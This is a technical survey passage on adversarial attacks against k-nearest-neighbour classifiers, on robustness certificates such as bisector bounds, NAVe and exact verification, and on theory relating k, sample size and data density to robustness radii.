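Yang and colleagues define their region-based attack for any "(s, m)-decomposable" classifier. Such a classifier splits the input space into s convex polyhedra, each described by at most m linear constraints, and its output is constant on each one. A 1-NN classifier is (n, n − 1)-decomposable and a k-NN classifier is (C(n, k), k(n − k))-decomposable. A decision tree with L leaves and depth D is (L, D)-decomposable, and an ensemble of T such trees is (Lᵀ, DT)-decomposable. Histogram classifiers are also decomposable because their cells are cubes.

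The exact attack solves one convex program for each polyhedron with a different output, so its running time is s times a polynomial in m and the number of features. This is fast for a single decision tree but infeasible for k-NN with larger k. The approximate attack searches far fewer cells:

1. Find the s′ training points closest to z whose labels differ from the classifier's output at z.
2. For each of these points, find its own k nearest neighbours, which identify the order-k cell that contains it.
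3. Solve the program for each of these cells and return the shortest change found.

Yang and colleagues set s′ to 50 for 3-NN. In the four-point example, p and q both lie on the border between the two positive cells, so the attack finds the exact radius of 2.353.

Yang and colleagues argue that every cell searched this way has a different output from z because it contains a differently labelled training point, but this is true only for k = 1. For larger k, a single positive point surrounded by negative ones lies in a cell where the vote is negative, so the attack has to check the vote and skip cells with the same output as z. The attack is not exact even with s′ = n, because each training point lies in one cell, apart from ties, and the search therefore covers at most n of up to C(n, k) cells.

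The approximate attack is also evaluated on 3-NN, with the same nine two-class datasets and set-up as in the 1-NN comparison. The entries are again mean ℓ∞ distances. The direct attack now moves towards the centre of the k nearest opposing points.

| Dataset | Direct | Black-box | Kernel substitute | Region-based (s′ = 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian credit | 0.719 | 0.391 | 0.464 | 0.278 |
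| Breast cancer | 0.329 | 0.376 | 0.394 | 0.204 |
| Forest cover | 0.200 | 0.259 | 0.280 | 0.108 |
| Diabetes | 0.130 | 0.143 | 0.191 | 0.078 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0 against 6 | 0.129 | 0.169 | 0.202 | 0.051 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 3 against 5 | 0.234 | 0.238 | 0.266 | 0.094 |
| Fourclass | 0.101 | 0.113 | 0.134 | 0.096 |
| Halfmoon | 0.105 | 0.132 | 0.115 | 0.096 |
| MNIST, 1 against 7 | 0.221 | 0.261 | 0.269 | 0.097 |

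The region-based attack finds the smallest changes on every dataset. On MNIST, the direct attack finds changes 2.3 times as large, and the black-box attack finds changes 2.7 times as large. On the two datasets with two features, the best of the other attacks finds changes at most 10% larger.

These radii are all approximate. On MNIST, 3-NN looks about 39% more robust than 1-NN (a mean of 0.097 against an exact mean of 0.070), but an unknown part of that difference may come from cells that the approximate attack did not search.

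### Replacing the vote with a smooth function

Gradient attacks do not use cells. The smooth average that Papernot and colleagues used against 1-NN does not imitate an equal vote among k neighbours. *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors* (Sitawarin and Wagner, 2019) introduces a loss that does. Minimising this loss moves the input towards a small group of "guide samples" from another class until they all lie within a threshold distance η. This threshold is the distance from the original input to its k-th neighbour.

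The improved version of 2020 minimises

Σ max{wᵢ(‖gᵢ − (z + δ)‖² − η²) + Δ, 0} + c‖δ‖²,

where the sum runs over m guide samples gᵢ. Half of them are opposing points with weight wᵢ = 1, which add to the loss when they are farther away than η. The other half are the nearest own-label points with weight −1, which add to the loss when they are closer than η. The small constant Δ (for example 10⁻⁵) prevents ties, and c sets the penalty on large changes. The attack runs as follows:

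1. Start from z with a little random noise and take gradient steps on the loss.
2. Every 20 steps, recompute η and the guide samples, because the neighbours change as the input moves.
3. Repeat with different values of c, using binary search, and keep the smallest change that actually flips the k-NN vote.
4. Start again from each of the three nearest training points of other classes, in case the first run got stuck.

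Sitawarin and Wagner used k + 1 guide samples for plain k-NN. With this choice, bringing the loss to about zero can take a larger perturbation than changing the vote. In the four-point example the guide samples are p, q, a and b, and the loss falls to about zero only when p and q are both closer than a and b. The nearest such point is (0, 2.4), but the vote already flips at distance 2.353, where a is still among the three nearest neighbours. The penalty on ‖δ‖ and the check on the actual vote can remove some of this excess distance, but they are not guaranteed to.

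Their comparison on MNIST digits 3 and 5 also covered k = 3 and k = 5. Each cell below gives the mean ℓ2 distance and the approximate total running time.

| Attack | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region-based, approximate | 2.475 (2 hours) | 2.986 (11 hours) | 3.247 (44 hours) |
| Gradient, 2019 | 3.434 (1 minute) | 3.913 (1 minute) | 3.976 (1 minute) |
| Gradient, 2020 | 2.748 (5 minutes) | 2.967 (5 minutes) | 3.091 (5 minutes) |

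At k = 1 the approximate region-based attack matches the exact mean and beats both gradient attacks. At k = 3 the 2020 gradient attack is slightly better than the region-based attack, and at k = 5 it is 5% better and takes less than 1% of the time. The gradient attack is faster partly because it can run on a graphics processor, while the region-based attack calls a general-purpose solver. But the region-based attack also slows down as k increases, because the number of constraints in each program grows in proportion to k.

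The gradient attack also scales to larger problems. On all ten MNIST digits, it fooled a 5-NN classifier on each of the 100 test images, with a mean ℓ2 distance of 2.187. The 2019 attack fooled it on 97% of the images with a mean distance of 3.319, so relying on the older attack would have overstated the radius by about half.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2019) took a different approach in *AdvKnn*, training a network to imitate the vote with k = 75. They computed the share of the 75 neighbours in each class and trained a single fully connected layer to reproduce those shares, which show how close each vote is, unlike the winning label alone. They then ran standard gradient attacks on the imitation and tested the resulting inputs on the real k-NN classifier.

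Their classifier searched a neural network's features instead of pixels, so the results are weak evidence about plain k-NN. They compared attacks through the imitation with attacks on the underlying network alone, using the fast gradient sign method and its iterative version, which takes many small steps. The table gives k-NN's accuracy under attack.

| Dataset | Single step, network | Single step, imitation | Iterative, network | Iterative, imitation |
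|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 44.48% | 15.28% | 2.14% | 1.03% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 23.59% | 16.37% | 15.26% | 9.28% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 23.23% | 11.87% | 5.82% | 7.54% |

The imitation helps the single-step attack most. Without it, the iterative attack does nearly as well on MNIST and better on Fashion-MNIST, so much of the success comes from attacking the feature extractor.

### Searching outwards through neighbouring cells

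The region-based attack moves to cells around opposing training points, so it may miss a closer adversarial cell that contains no training point. *Adversarial Examples for k-Nearest Neighbor Classifiers Based on Higher-Order Voronoi Diagrams* (Sitawarin, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2021) presents GeoAdEx, an algorithm that searches outwards from z instead. It uses the fact that crossing a face between two order-k cells replaces exactly one of the k neighbours.

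1. Find the cell that contains z, compute the distance from z to each of its faces with a quadratic program, and put the faces in a queue ordered by distance.
2. Take the nearest face out of the queue and look at the unvisited cell on the other side.
3. If that cell has a different vote, stop. The distance to the face is the exact radius.
4. Otherwise, compute the distances to the new cell's faces, add them to the queue and return to step 2.

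The search is exact because every face that the straight line from z to the nearest adversarial point crosses is no farther from z than that point. Until the search reaches an adversarial cell, the queue holds at least one face that is no farther away than the nearest adversarial point. In the four-point example, the starting cell {a, b, p} has three candidate faces, one for replacing each member with q. Replacing p with q gives an empty cell, so that face does not exist. The other two faces are both at distance 2.353 and lead to positive cells, so the search stops after one step.

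The algorithm also keeps track of the closest adversarial face found so far and discards any face farther away. If the search runs out of time, the distance to that adversarial face is an upper bound on the radius, and the distance to the last face taken from the queue is a lower bound.

In the worst case the search can still visit all C(n, k) cells, and each cell has up to k(n − k) candidate faces. Sitawarin and colleagues prove that the new neighbour must share an ordinary Voronoi face with at least one of the current k points, which rules out many candidates. Finding ordinary Voronoi neighbours takes a lot of computation in high dimensions, so for larger k they consider only the m training points closest to each current neighbour, which leaves at most k²m candidates per cell. This approximation can miss faces, so the search no longer guarantees an optimal result or a lower bound. Any adversarial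 example it returns is still valid, because the algorithm uses all the constraints when it computes distances to adversarial cells.

They compared the attacks on seven datasets, with 100 test points in each of ten random splits. The entries are mean ℓ2 distances, so they cannot be compared with the ℓ∞ distances in Yang and colleagues' experiment. "Gradient" is the 2020 attack.

| Dataset | Gradient, k = 3 | Region-based, k = 3 | GeoAdEx, k = 3 | Gradient, k = 7 | Region-based, k = 7 | GeoAdEx, k = 7 |
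|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian credit | 0.424 | 0.466 | 0.365 | 0.511 | 0.601 | 0.513 |
| Forest cover | 0.193 | 0.239 | 0.145 | 0.253 | 0.334 | 0.215 |
| Diabetes | 0.106 | 0.139 | 0.079 | 0.126 | 0.201 | 0.120 |
| Fourclass | 0.108 | 0.121 | 0.107 | 0.113 | 0.140 | 0.111 |
| Gaussian (synthetic) | 0.044 | 0.114 | 0.043 | 0.046 | 0.220 | 0.043 |
| Letters | 0.113 | 0.137 | 0.109 | 0.113 | 0.164 | 0.115 |
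| Fashion-MNIST, 0 against 6 | 0.155 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.166 | 0.233 | 0.169 |

GeoAdEx found the smallest mean change on all seven datasets for k = 3 and k = 5, and on four for k = 7. Its average advantage over the best competitor fell from 11% at k = 3 to 8% at k = 5 and 4% at k = 7. At k = 3, the advantage was clearly larger than the uncertainty between runs on only three datasets (Australian credit, forest cover and diabetes). A heuristic extension of Wang, Liu and colleagues' 1-NN method ranked between the gradient and region-based attacks in every comparison.

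The Gaussian results show that a weak attack can distort conclusions about k. Raising k from 3 to 7 nearly doubles the robustness measured by the region-based attack, from 0.114 to 0.220, but GeoAdEx finds a mean of 0.043 at both values of k. One likely reason for the gap is that the classes overlap. Many opposing points near z then sit among own-label points, so the classifier gives their cells the same label as z and the region-based attack has to go farther.

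GeoAdEx is slow, in some cases taking ten times as long as the next best attack. With a time limit of about one second per test point, at least one other attack was both faster and more effective on Australian credit and diabetes. With longer time limits, GeoAdEx found changes smaller than those of the next best attack by 10% on Australian credit, 15% on forest cover and 20% on diabetes, whereas the other attacks gained little from extra time. Using the 2020 gradient attack to supply an initial upper bound cut GeoAdEx's running time by between 2% and 75%, depending on the dataset.

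### Choosing an attack

For 3-NN with about 100 training points, solving the program for every cell is still practical, since there are at most 161,700 cells with 291 constraints each. With thousands of points, a few dozen features and k up to about 7, GeoAdEx is the strongest choice under ℓ2 if time allows, especially when classes overlap and the nearest adversarial cell is close. Sitawarin and colleagues tested it on training sets of more than ten thousand points.

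The 2020 gradient attack is the practical option when the data has hundreds of features or tens of thousands of points, or when k is in the dozens. However, Sitawarin and Wagner report that gradient methods generally do poorly at finding the smallest ℓ∞ change. The region-based attack suits an ℓ∞ budget better because it minimises that distance directly, but its results become less reliable as k grows.

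An evaluator can also run several attacks and keep the smallest change found for each test point.

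## Certificates for k-nearest-neighbour predictions

A successful attack gives an upper bound on the robustness radius, and a certificate gives a lower bound. If an attack on some input succeeds with a change of size 2.4 and a certificate covers every change up to size 2, the radius lies between 2 and 2.4.

Many certification tools (verifiers) check one size of change r at a time and either certify an input or fail to. A verifier is sound if it never certifies an input whose prediction can be flipped by a change of size r or less. It is complete if it certifies every input whose prediction no such change can flip. Only a sound verifier's certificates guarantee robustness. If a complete verifier fails to certify an input, an adversarial example exists within r, whereas an incomplete verifier may fail on a robust input because its proof was too weak.

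An exact attack is also a complete verifier, since the exact radius determines whether the prediction is robust at any given r. GeoAdEx, which searches outward through neighbouring cells, is therefore complete when it uses every face and runs to the end. The hardness results also apply to complete verification. Barceló and colleagues' proof implies that when classifier and attacker both use ℓ2 and k is part of the input, no complete verifier runs in polynomial time unless P = NP. The faster certificates below avoid this hardness by giving up completeness.

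These certificates all assume that the training data are fixed. *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, by Jia, Liu and colleagues, and *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN* (2023) instead certify that a prediction survives changes to the training set. They give no bound on how far the test input can move without changing the prediction.

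### A certificate from two distances

Suppose there are two labels and k = 2m − 1, so a label needs m votes to win. The classifier keeps its label at an input exactly when the m-th nearest training point with that label is closer than the m-th nearest with the other label. Then at most m − 1 points with the other label are closer than the m-th point with the kept label, so the m nearest points with the kept label are all among the 2m − 1 nearest.

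Let S be the distance from z to its m-th nearest own-label point and O the distance to its m-th nearest opposing point. Now move z by r. The m own-label points that were within S are still within S + r, so the m-th nearest own-label point is at most S + r away, even if it is no longer the same point. All but m − 1 of the opposing points were at least O away and are still at least O − r away. The label therefore cannot change until S + r reaches O − r, which gives

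ρ ≥ (O − S)/2.

For k = 1, this certificate is the triangle-inequality certificate for 1-NN. In the four-point example, the negative points a and b are both at distance 1 from z, and the positive points p and q are at distances 4 and 5. With k = 3, m is 2, S is 1 and O is 5, so the certified radius is 2, while the exact radius is 2.353.

A cruder certificate requires the set of three nearest neighbours to stay the same. Its radius is only 0.5, half the gap between the third and fourth nearest distances, 4 and 5. Much of the loss comes from ruling out a swap between p and q, which would not change the vote because they have the same label.

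With more than two labels, the certificate remains sound if all the other labels are treated as one opposing label, because a label with m of the 2m − 1 votes wins however the rest are divided. But the certificate gives no guarantee for an input whose label won with fewer than m votes.

The argument needs only the triangle inequality, so it works for any metric, provided the attacker's budget is measured in the same one. If the classifier searches by ℓ2 and the attacker can change each of d features by up to ε, the ℓ2 length of the change can reach ε√d, so the certified ε is (O − S)/(2√d). For the 784 pixels of MNIST, this is the ℓ2 certificate divided by 28. Computing the certificate still takes only one pass over the training set and gives a radius directly.

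### Bisectors when k is larger than one

For 1-NN, the bisector bound is at least as good as the triangle-inequality certificate. Wang, Liu and colleagues extended it to larger k.

Let C_ij be the distance from z to the bisector of own-label point x_i and opposing point x_j, or 0 if z is already on x_j's side. To flip the label, an attacker must bring m opposing points closer than all but m − 1 of the own-label points. For any one opposing point x_j, the attacker can leave m − 1 bisectors uncrossed. Even if these are the m − 1 farthest, the change must be at least as long as the m-th largest value of C_ij over i. Call this D_j. The attacker needs m opposing points, and at least one of them must cost as much as the m-th smallest D_j. Hence

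ρ ≥ m-th smallest over j of (m-th largest over i of C_ij).

In the four-point example, D is 1.819 for p and 2.353 for q. The bound is the second smallest value, 2.353, which equals the exact radius because the shortest move that brings q level with b also brings p closer than b. The attacker therefore needs no extra distance for the second opposing point.

Under ℓ2 this bound is never worse than (O − S)/2. Each of the m nearest own-label points is within S of z, so its bisector with x_j is at least (‖x_j − z‖₂ − S)/2 from z. D_j is therefore at least that large, and the m-th smallest D_j is at least (O − S)/2.

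The computation takes the same order of time for every k, but it uses a bisector for each pair of own-label and opposing points. An MNIST image has roughly 6,000 × 54,000 such pairs, or 324 million. Using only some of the own-label points saves time, and the resulting bound is still valid but may be lower.

Wang, Liu and colleagues tested the bound on 100 correctly classified MNIST images of the digits 0 and 8. They compared it with a greedy attack that solves an optimisation problem to move an image closer to m points with the other label than to any point with its own label. The attack then drops the constraints for m − 1 own-label points that were limiting the solution and solves the problem again. The table gives mean ℓ2 distances.

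| k | Certified radius | Smallest change found by the attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.268 | 2.494 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 2.230 | 3.089 | 1.39 |
| 5 | 2.201 | 3.417 | 1.55 |
| 7 | 2.193 | 3.636 | 1.66 |
| 9 | 2.183 | 3.786 | 1.73 |

Wang, Liu and colleagues describe both sets of bounds as tight, which is fair at k = 1, but at k = 9 the mean attack distance is 73% above the mean certified radius. As k rises from 1 to 9, the certified radius falls by 4% while the attack distance rises by 52%. These figures alone are not enough to determine whether a larger k made the classifier more robust.

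Some of the gap must come from the certificate, which relaxes the attacker's problem in two ways. It counts the distance to only one bisector per opposing point, although a real change has to cross many at once. It also lets the attacker ignore a different group of m − 1 own-label points for each opposing point, whereas a real attack must ignore the same group for all of them. The rest comes from the attack, which is a heuristic.

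### Abstract interpretation: running k-NN on a whole region

Abstract interpretation is a technique from software verification. It runs a program once on a symbolic description of a whole set of inputs and rounds outwards at every step, so the result covers everything the program could output on that set. NAVe, a verifier first presented in 2023, applies this to k-NN as follows:

1. Describe the attack region as a box in which each feature can vary by up to ε. The box is exact for an ℓ∞ attacker. For an ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker it contains the true region, so the verifier stays sound but loses precision.
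2. For each training point, compute the smallest and largest distance to any input in the box.
3. Take the k training points with the smallest minimum distances, in order. A point's vote is certain if its largest distance is below the smallest distance of every differently labelled point still in the queue. Otherwise its vote is only possible.
4. Add possible votes from points outside the first k that could still enter, to get a minimum and maximum count for each label.
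5. Tighten the counts using the fact that they sum to k. If k = 7 and the two labels have 2 to 4 votes and 1 to 3 votes, the true counts must be 4 and 3.
6. Return every label that could still win. If there is only one, the input is certified.

On the four-point example with ℓ2 search, these rules certify ε up to about 1.325, whereas the exact ℓ∞ radius is 2. At ε = 1.5, the distance to a can be as large as 2.92 and the distance to p as small as 2.5, so step 3 treats a's vote as uncertain because p might be closer. But q is always at least 3.5 away, so a and b are closer than q everywhere in the box, the three neighbours are always a, b and p, and the label cannot change. A rule that made full use of the same distance ranges would certify ε up to about 1.746.

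The remaining loss comes from computing each range separately, as if the attacker could choose a different change to the input for each training point. Suppose the training points are 2 and 3 on a line and the region runs from −1 to 1. The distance to 2 ranges from 1 to 3, and the distance to 3 ranges from 2 to 4. These ranges overlap, although every point in the region is closer to 2 than to 3.

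NAVe can instead use zonotopes, expressions that track the attacker's choice as a variable. If e is the attacker's position, between −1 and 1, the distances are 2 − e and 3 − e, and subtracting one from the other cancels e. This works less well for squared distances, because the zonotope replaces each square with a new independent variable, so squares that should cancel do not. With training points 0 and 4.1 and a region from 0 to 2, plain intervals are enough to prove that 0 is always closer under ℓ2, but zonotopes are not.

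NAVe's developers tested it on seven datasets with features scaled to the range 0 to 1, for k = 1, 3, 5 and 7 and for both ℓ1 and ℓ2 search. They measured the share of test inputs whose predicted label provably stays the same under every change of up to ε per feature, whether or not that label is correct. Zonotopes certified at least as many inputs as intervals in every comparison except one, on German credit, an additional dataset from their fairness tests. There, with k = 1 and ε = 0.02, intervals certified one more input than zonotopes (85% versus 84.5%).

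With zonotopes, NAVe certified more than 80% of inputs for every k and both distances at the following values of ε:

| Dataset | More than 80% certified for ε up to |
|---|---|
| Australian credit | 0.1 |
| Breast cancer | 0.05 |
| Fourclass, Pendigits | 0.03 |
| Diabetes, Letter, Satimage | 0.005 |

The exact 1-NN radii computed by Yang and colleagues rank the four datasets common to both studies in the same order as the table. The table's ranking therefore probably reflects the data as well as the verifier's precision. The verifier's developers suggest that Letter's large training set also hurts its result, because more points produce more overlapping ranges.

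A certified label can still be wrong. On the diabetes dataset, NAVe certified more than 80% of inputs at ε up to 0.005, but only around 60% were both certified and correct, since k-NN classifies only about 70% of that test set correctly. On the Australian credit dataset at ε = 0.001, NAVe certified every input, so robust accuracy equalled ordinary accuracy.

Categorical features need separate treatment. A standard encoding turns a colour into three features, for red, green and blue, and sets exactly one of them to 1. A box around such an input also contains points that match no colour, which weakens the proof. NAVe avoids this by checking each combination of categories separately. The check is exact if only categories change, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of categorical features involved.

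The developers used this check to measure fairness. On COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, changing only the recorded race left the prediction unchanged for 64.7% of test inputs, averaged over the four values of k. On German credit, changing only gender left it unchanged for 83.8%.

### Exact certification by splitting the region

For two training points, a verifier can avoid the loss from separate ranges altogether. Under ℓ2, the squared terms in the two distances cancel. A point u is closer than a point v everywhere in a box with centre c and half-width ε exactly when

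‖c − v‖² − ‖c − u‖² > 2ε‖u − v‖₁.

The right-hand side is the most the attacker can reduce the difference on the left, by moving every feature by ε towards v. ℓ1 search has a similar exact test, because the attacker can change each feature independently, so the verifier can find the worst case one feature at a time.

These comparisons form a graph with an arrow from u to v when u is closer than v throughout the box. A point with k or more arrows pointing to it is never among the k nearest in that box. In the four-point example with k = 3, a, b and p all have arrows to q for every ε below 2, so q never gets a vote and the certified radius equals the exact ℓ∞ radius.

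Even with exact comparisons, one graph for the whole region can be inconclusive because the order of the points by distance can differ from one part of the region to another. This happens in the 1-NN example with only a, b and p, where the exact ℓ∞ radius is 1.875. At ε = 1.7, neither a nor b is closer than p everywhere in the box, because the attacker can move up and to the right, away from a, or up and to the left, away from b. If the box is cut into four equal squares, b is always closer than p in the two right-hand squares, and a is always closer than p in the two left-hand squares. So p is never the nearest point, and the input is certified. The same cut works for every ε below 1.875, while without it the graph certifies only up to 1.5.

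Ranzato, Shakeel and Zanella (2025) combine these two ideas in a sound and complete verifier in *Exact Robustness Certification of k-Nearest Neighbors*. The verifier divides the attack region into hypercubes and analyses an "adversarial proximity precedence graph", which represents which training points can be closer than others to the perturbed input. Shakeel explains in *Exact Robustness Certification of k-Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* that the algorithm collects the labels that the classifier can output in the region. If it finds only one, no change within the region can alter the prediction; otherwise, the input is fragile.

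Ranzato and colleagues report significantly higher certification rates than earlier methods, which they say left many robust inputs uncertified. Shakeel evaluated a Python implementation on seven datasets for robustness and four for fairness, and reports that it verified more than 90% of samples. That share depends on k and the size of the changes as much as on the verifier, so it does not measure the improvement over NAVe. With a complete method, an uncertified input is known to be fragile, so the certified share is the true share of robust inputs at that ε.

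### How the cost grows

Splitting takes a lot of computation in high dimensions. Halving the range of every feature once produces 2^d boxes, or 4 for two features, 16,384 for the 14 features of Australian credit and about 10^236 for the pixels of an MNIST image. A practical method has to split only where the comparisons are undecided. In the example with a, b and p, a single cut between left and right is enough.

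A larger ε leaves more comparisons undecided, because the right-hand side of the ℓ2 test grows in proportion to ε while the left-hand side stays the same. More training points can then be among the k nearest, so the verifier has to check more possible votes. The order-statistic and bisector certificates avoid this growth because they compute a radius without fixing ε.

NAVe's running time grows mainly with the number of training points and features. It was slowest on COMPAS with ℓ2 search and zonotopes, averaging about four minutes per input for each ε, covering all four values of k, on a virtual machine with one processor and 1 GB of memory. Encoding the categories in COMPAS increases the number of features from 10 to 370.

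An evaluator can avoid much of this computation by running the fastest methods first. The order-statistic certificate settles the easiest inputs, the bisector bound settles some of the rest, and an attack identifies many of the fragile ones. Only inputs still undecided at the chosen ε need an exact verifier.

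## How k, sample size and data density govern robustness

An exact radius or a certificate shows how fragile one trained classifier is, but not whether more data or a different k would help. In a 2018 paper, Wang and colleagues addressed that question by separating three sources of fragility, which they compare to bias, variance and algorithmic effects in ordinary statistical learning.

### Three sources of fragility

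Distributional robustness measures how robust a training procedure, such as 3-NN, becomes as the number of training points n goes to infinity. It is the limit of the share of random inputs at which the trained classifier has a robustness radius of at least r, averaged over training sets. If this limit is low, collecting more data will not make the classifier robust.

Finite-sample robustness is the share of inputs whose robustness radius is at least a given size when the classifier is trained on the n examples actually available. A procedure can be robust in the limit of infinite data but fragile with 500 examples, in which case more data helps. Algorithmic robustness covers differences between training procedures, since two variants of nearest neighbours trained on the same examples can have very different robustness radii.

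The categories overlap because the limit that defines distributional robustness depends on the procedure as well as the data. In k-NN, for example, a fixed k and a k that grows with n can have opposite limits on the same distribution.

### Fixed k: more data shrinks the radius

Suppose the inputs have a density, and η, the probability of label 1, is continuous near x and strictly between 0 and 1 there. Wang and colleagues prove that for any fixed k the robustness radius of k-NN at x then tends to 0 as n grows. (The convergence is in probability, so for any ε the chance of a radius above ε goes to zero.) The proof goes as follows:

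1. Choose any distance ε and draw m small balls that do not overlap, all centred within ε of x. Call them pockets.
2. With enough training data, every pocket contains at least k training points. The k nearest neighbours of a pocket's centre then all lie inside that pocket, so the votes at different centres are independent.
3. Each centre has some fixed chance, however small, that all k of its neighbours have label 0, and some fixed chance that they all have label 1.
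4. With enough pockets, at least one centre of each kind almost certainly exists. Whatever label the classifier gives x, one of these two centres has the other label, and it is less than ε away.

With η = 0.9 and k = 3, all three neighbours have the minority label with probability 0.1³ = 0.001. Among 3,000 pockets, the chance that this happens in at least one is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%.

The proof's condition is stricter than an attack requires, since two minority votes out of three are enough to flip the label. The table below counts every pocket in which the minority label wins the vote, again for η = 0.9.

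| k | Chance that the minority wins in one pocket | Pockets needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 29 |
| 3 | 0.028 | 106 |
| 5 | 0.0086 | 349 |
| 9 | 0.00089 | about 3,360 |
| 21 | 0.0000014 | about 2.2 million |

Each pocket needs at least k training points, so these figures correspond to about 320 points within the attacker's reach for k = 3 and about 46 million for k = 21. Pockets can overlap, so an attacker will often succeed with fewer points. Even so, when labels are only slightly noisy, a moderate k keeps the classifier robust up to much larger sample sizes. It helps much less when η is close to 1/2. At η = 0.6, the minority label wins the vote in a 21-point pocket about 17% of the time, so 16 pockets are enough.

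The radius can also shrink slowly. If inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and η is 0.9 everywhere, the nearest minority-labelled point is on average about 5/n away, or 0.05 for 100 training points and 0.0005 for 10,000. In d dimensions, halving that distance takes 2^d times as much data, which is four times as much in two dimensions and about a million times as much in twenty. The theorem therefore describes dense, low-dimensional data well, but sparse data may have far too few points for it to take effect.

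A nearest-neighbour classifier's accuracy does not indicate its robustness. For example, when inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and the probability of label 1 at x is η(x) = x, the Bayes classifier switches label at 0.5. It has accuracy 0.75 and astuteness 0.64 at radius 0.1. As n grows, the accuracy of 1-NN tends to 0.67 and that of 3-NN to 0.70, but the astuteness of both at this radius tends to 0.

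The condition that η lies strictly between 0 and 1 is essential. Wang and colleagues show that k-NN with a fixed k becomes robust as data accumulates if labels are certain over a wide enough region, because that region contains no minority-label points to form a pocket.

### Large k: making every vote reliable at once

For ordinary accuracy, the vote only has to be right at a random input, and k can grow arbitrarily slowly with the sample size as long as it keeps growing. An attacker can search the whole neighbourhood of x for a point where the vote is wrong, so robustness requires k to be large enough that the vote is right at every point in that neighbourhood.

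Wang and colleagues describe where this can work using regions they call robust strict interiors. The definition has two ingredients. The probability radius r_p(x) is the radius of the smallest ball around x that contains a random input with probability at least p. The margin Δ is the distance that η has to keep from 1/2. An input x is in the r-robust (p, Δ)-strict interior of label 1 if

η(x″) > 1/2 + Δ for every x′ within r of x and every x″ within r_p(x′) of x′.

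Here x′ is where the attacker moves the input, and x″ is a possible neighbour of x′. If p is about k/n, the ball of radius r_p(x′) holds about k training points, so the condition means that every neighbour the attacker could bring into the vote lies where label 1 is clearly more likely. The interior of label 0 is defined the same way, with η(x″) < 1/2 − Δ.

With p = 0 and Δ = 0, the interiors are regions where the Bayes classifier has a robustness radius of at least r. The large-k theorem compares k-NN with them. It requires

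k ≥ C√(dn log n + n log(1/δ)) / Δ,

where d is the number of features and C is a constant. With probability at least 1 − 3δ over the training set, k-NN then has a radius of at least r throughout the interiors with margin Δ and with p slightly above k/n. If Δ shrinks towards zero slowly enough for k/n to shrink too, the interiors expand towards those of the Bayes classifier, provided η is well enough behaved. In the limit, k-NN is robust wherever the Bayes classifier is.

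The dimension d limits how many different sets of voting neighbours an attacker can choose from. Balls in d dimensions can pick out only about n^(d+1) different subsets of n training points. Because this number is polynomial in n, the average labels in all these subsets can be close to their expected values at once.

In the example with η(x) = x and r = 0.1, the Bayes classifier is robust on the 80% of inputs that lie more than 0.1 from the boundary. With Δ = 0.05 and p = 0.1, the interiors cover only inputs below 0.3 or above 0.7, and the guaranteed astuteness is 0.51 instead of 0.64. Ignoring constants, the formula for k gives p = k/n = 0.1 (with k about 53,000) at about 530,000 training points, which is a large sample for a problem with one feature.

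### What the theorem demands of real data

The table gives √(dn ln n) for the three training sets in Wang and colleagues' experiments and for all of MNIST, leaving out the constant, δ and the division by Δ. The Abalone dataset records seven physical measurements of each shellfish, and the task is to tell older animals from younger ones.

| Training set | n | d | √(dn ln n) | Share of the training set |
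|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfmoon (synthetic) | 2,000 | 2 | 174 | 9% |
| Abalone | 500 | 7 | 147 | 29% |
| MNIST, 1 against 7 | 2,000 | 784 | 3,452 | 173% |
| MNIST, all digits | 60,000 | 784 | about 22,700 | 38% |

A practitioner might try only the first of these values. On the two-digit MNIST task, the formula gives a k larger than the number of training points. The full set has about 6,000 images of each digit, so at least 16,700 of the 22,700 neighbours would show a different digit from the input. Dividing by the margin raises k further, and with Δ = 0.1 even Halfmoon needs about 1,740 of its 2,000 points. Wang and colleagues call this k too high to use in practice and propose a 1-NN classifier with a modified training set instead.

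### The gap between the two regimes

A nearest-neighbour classifier with a fixed k is not robust where labels are noisy, but k of order √(dn log n) makes it robust. Wang and colleagues left open whether a k between these would also be enough, and whether robustness needs a much larger k than accuracy does.

Later work on accuracy suggests that k of order d log n may be enough for the large-k proof, which relies on estimating the probability of a ball and the probability of a label inside it. *An adaptive nearest neighbor rule for classification* (2019) proves that a label's share of the training points in a ball is close to its true probability there, at once for every ball that contains at least some multiple of d log n training points. *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (2018) uses a similar lemma for the probability of a ball, which also applies once k is at least of order d log n.

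The 2018 proof appears to support the smaller value. Its bound on the error of a vote grows with √k, so the vote is reliable when Δk exceeds a constant times √(k·d log n), plus a smaller term, which happens once k is of order d log n/Δ². The printed condition comes from solving a quadratic for √(k/n), but the theorem states the solution as a requirement on k/n. The theorem is still true, because k/n is smaller than its square root, but it requires more neighbours than the proof needs.

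The difference between the two formulas grows with n. For two features and Δ = 0.25, ignoring constants, the printed formula gives k of about 700 for 2,000 points and 21,000 for a million, while the smaller one, d ln n/Δ², gives about 240 and 440. In the example with η(x) = x, the smaller formula would reduce the required training set from 530,000 points to about 43,000. Its k is still too large for MNIST in pixel space, where d ln n is about 8,600 and dividing by Δ² = 0.0625 makes k more than twice the size of the training set.

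The pocket argument limits how much smaller k could be without losing robustness. For η = 0.9, the chance that the minority wins a vote of size k shrinks roughly like 0.6^k, while the number of separate pockets near x grows like n/k. If k grows more slowly than log n, the growth in the number of pockets outweighs the shrinking chance, and the radius still tends to 0. For a fixed dimension and margin, this puts the change from fragile to robust at k of order log n. This follows from the proofs in the 2018 paper and the later lemmas, but neither presents it as a result about robustness. The constants are large (the 2019 theorem has a factor of 1,000), and none of these formulas gives a k to use on a particular dataset.

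### Local density

Both high and low density can reduce robustness. Where training points are dense and labels are noisy, a small k is fragile because the attacker can reach many pockets where the prediction is wrong. Where points are sparse, the k nearest neighbours lie far from the input and may come from regions where another label is more likely. The definition of the interiors accounts for this effect of sparsity, because r_p(x′) is large where the density is low. An input in a sparse region can therefore be outside the interior at a given k even if the Bayes classifier is robust there.

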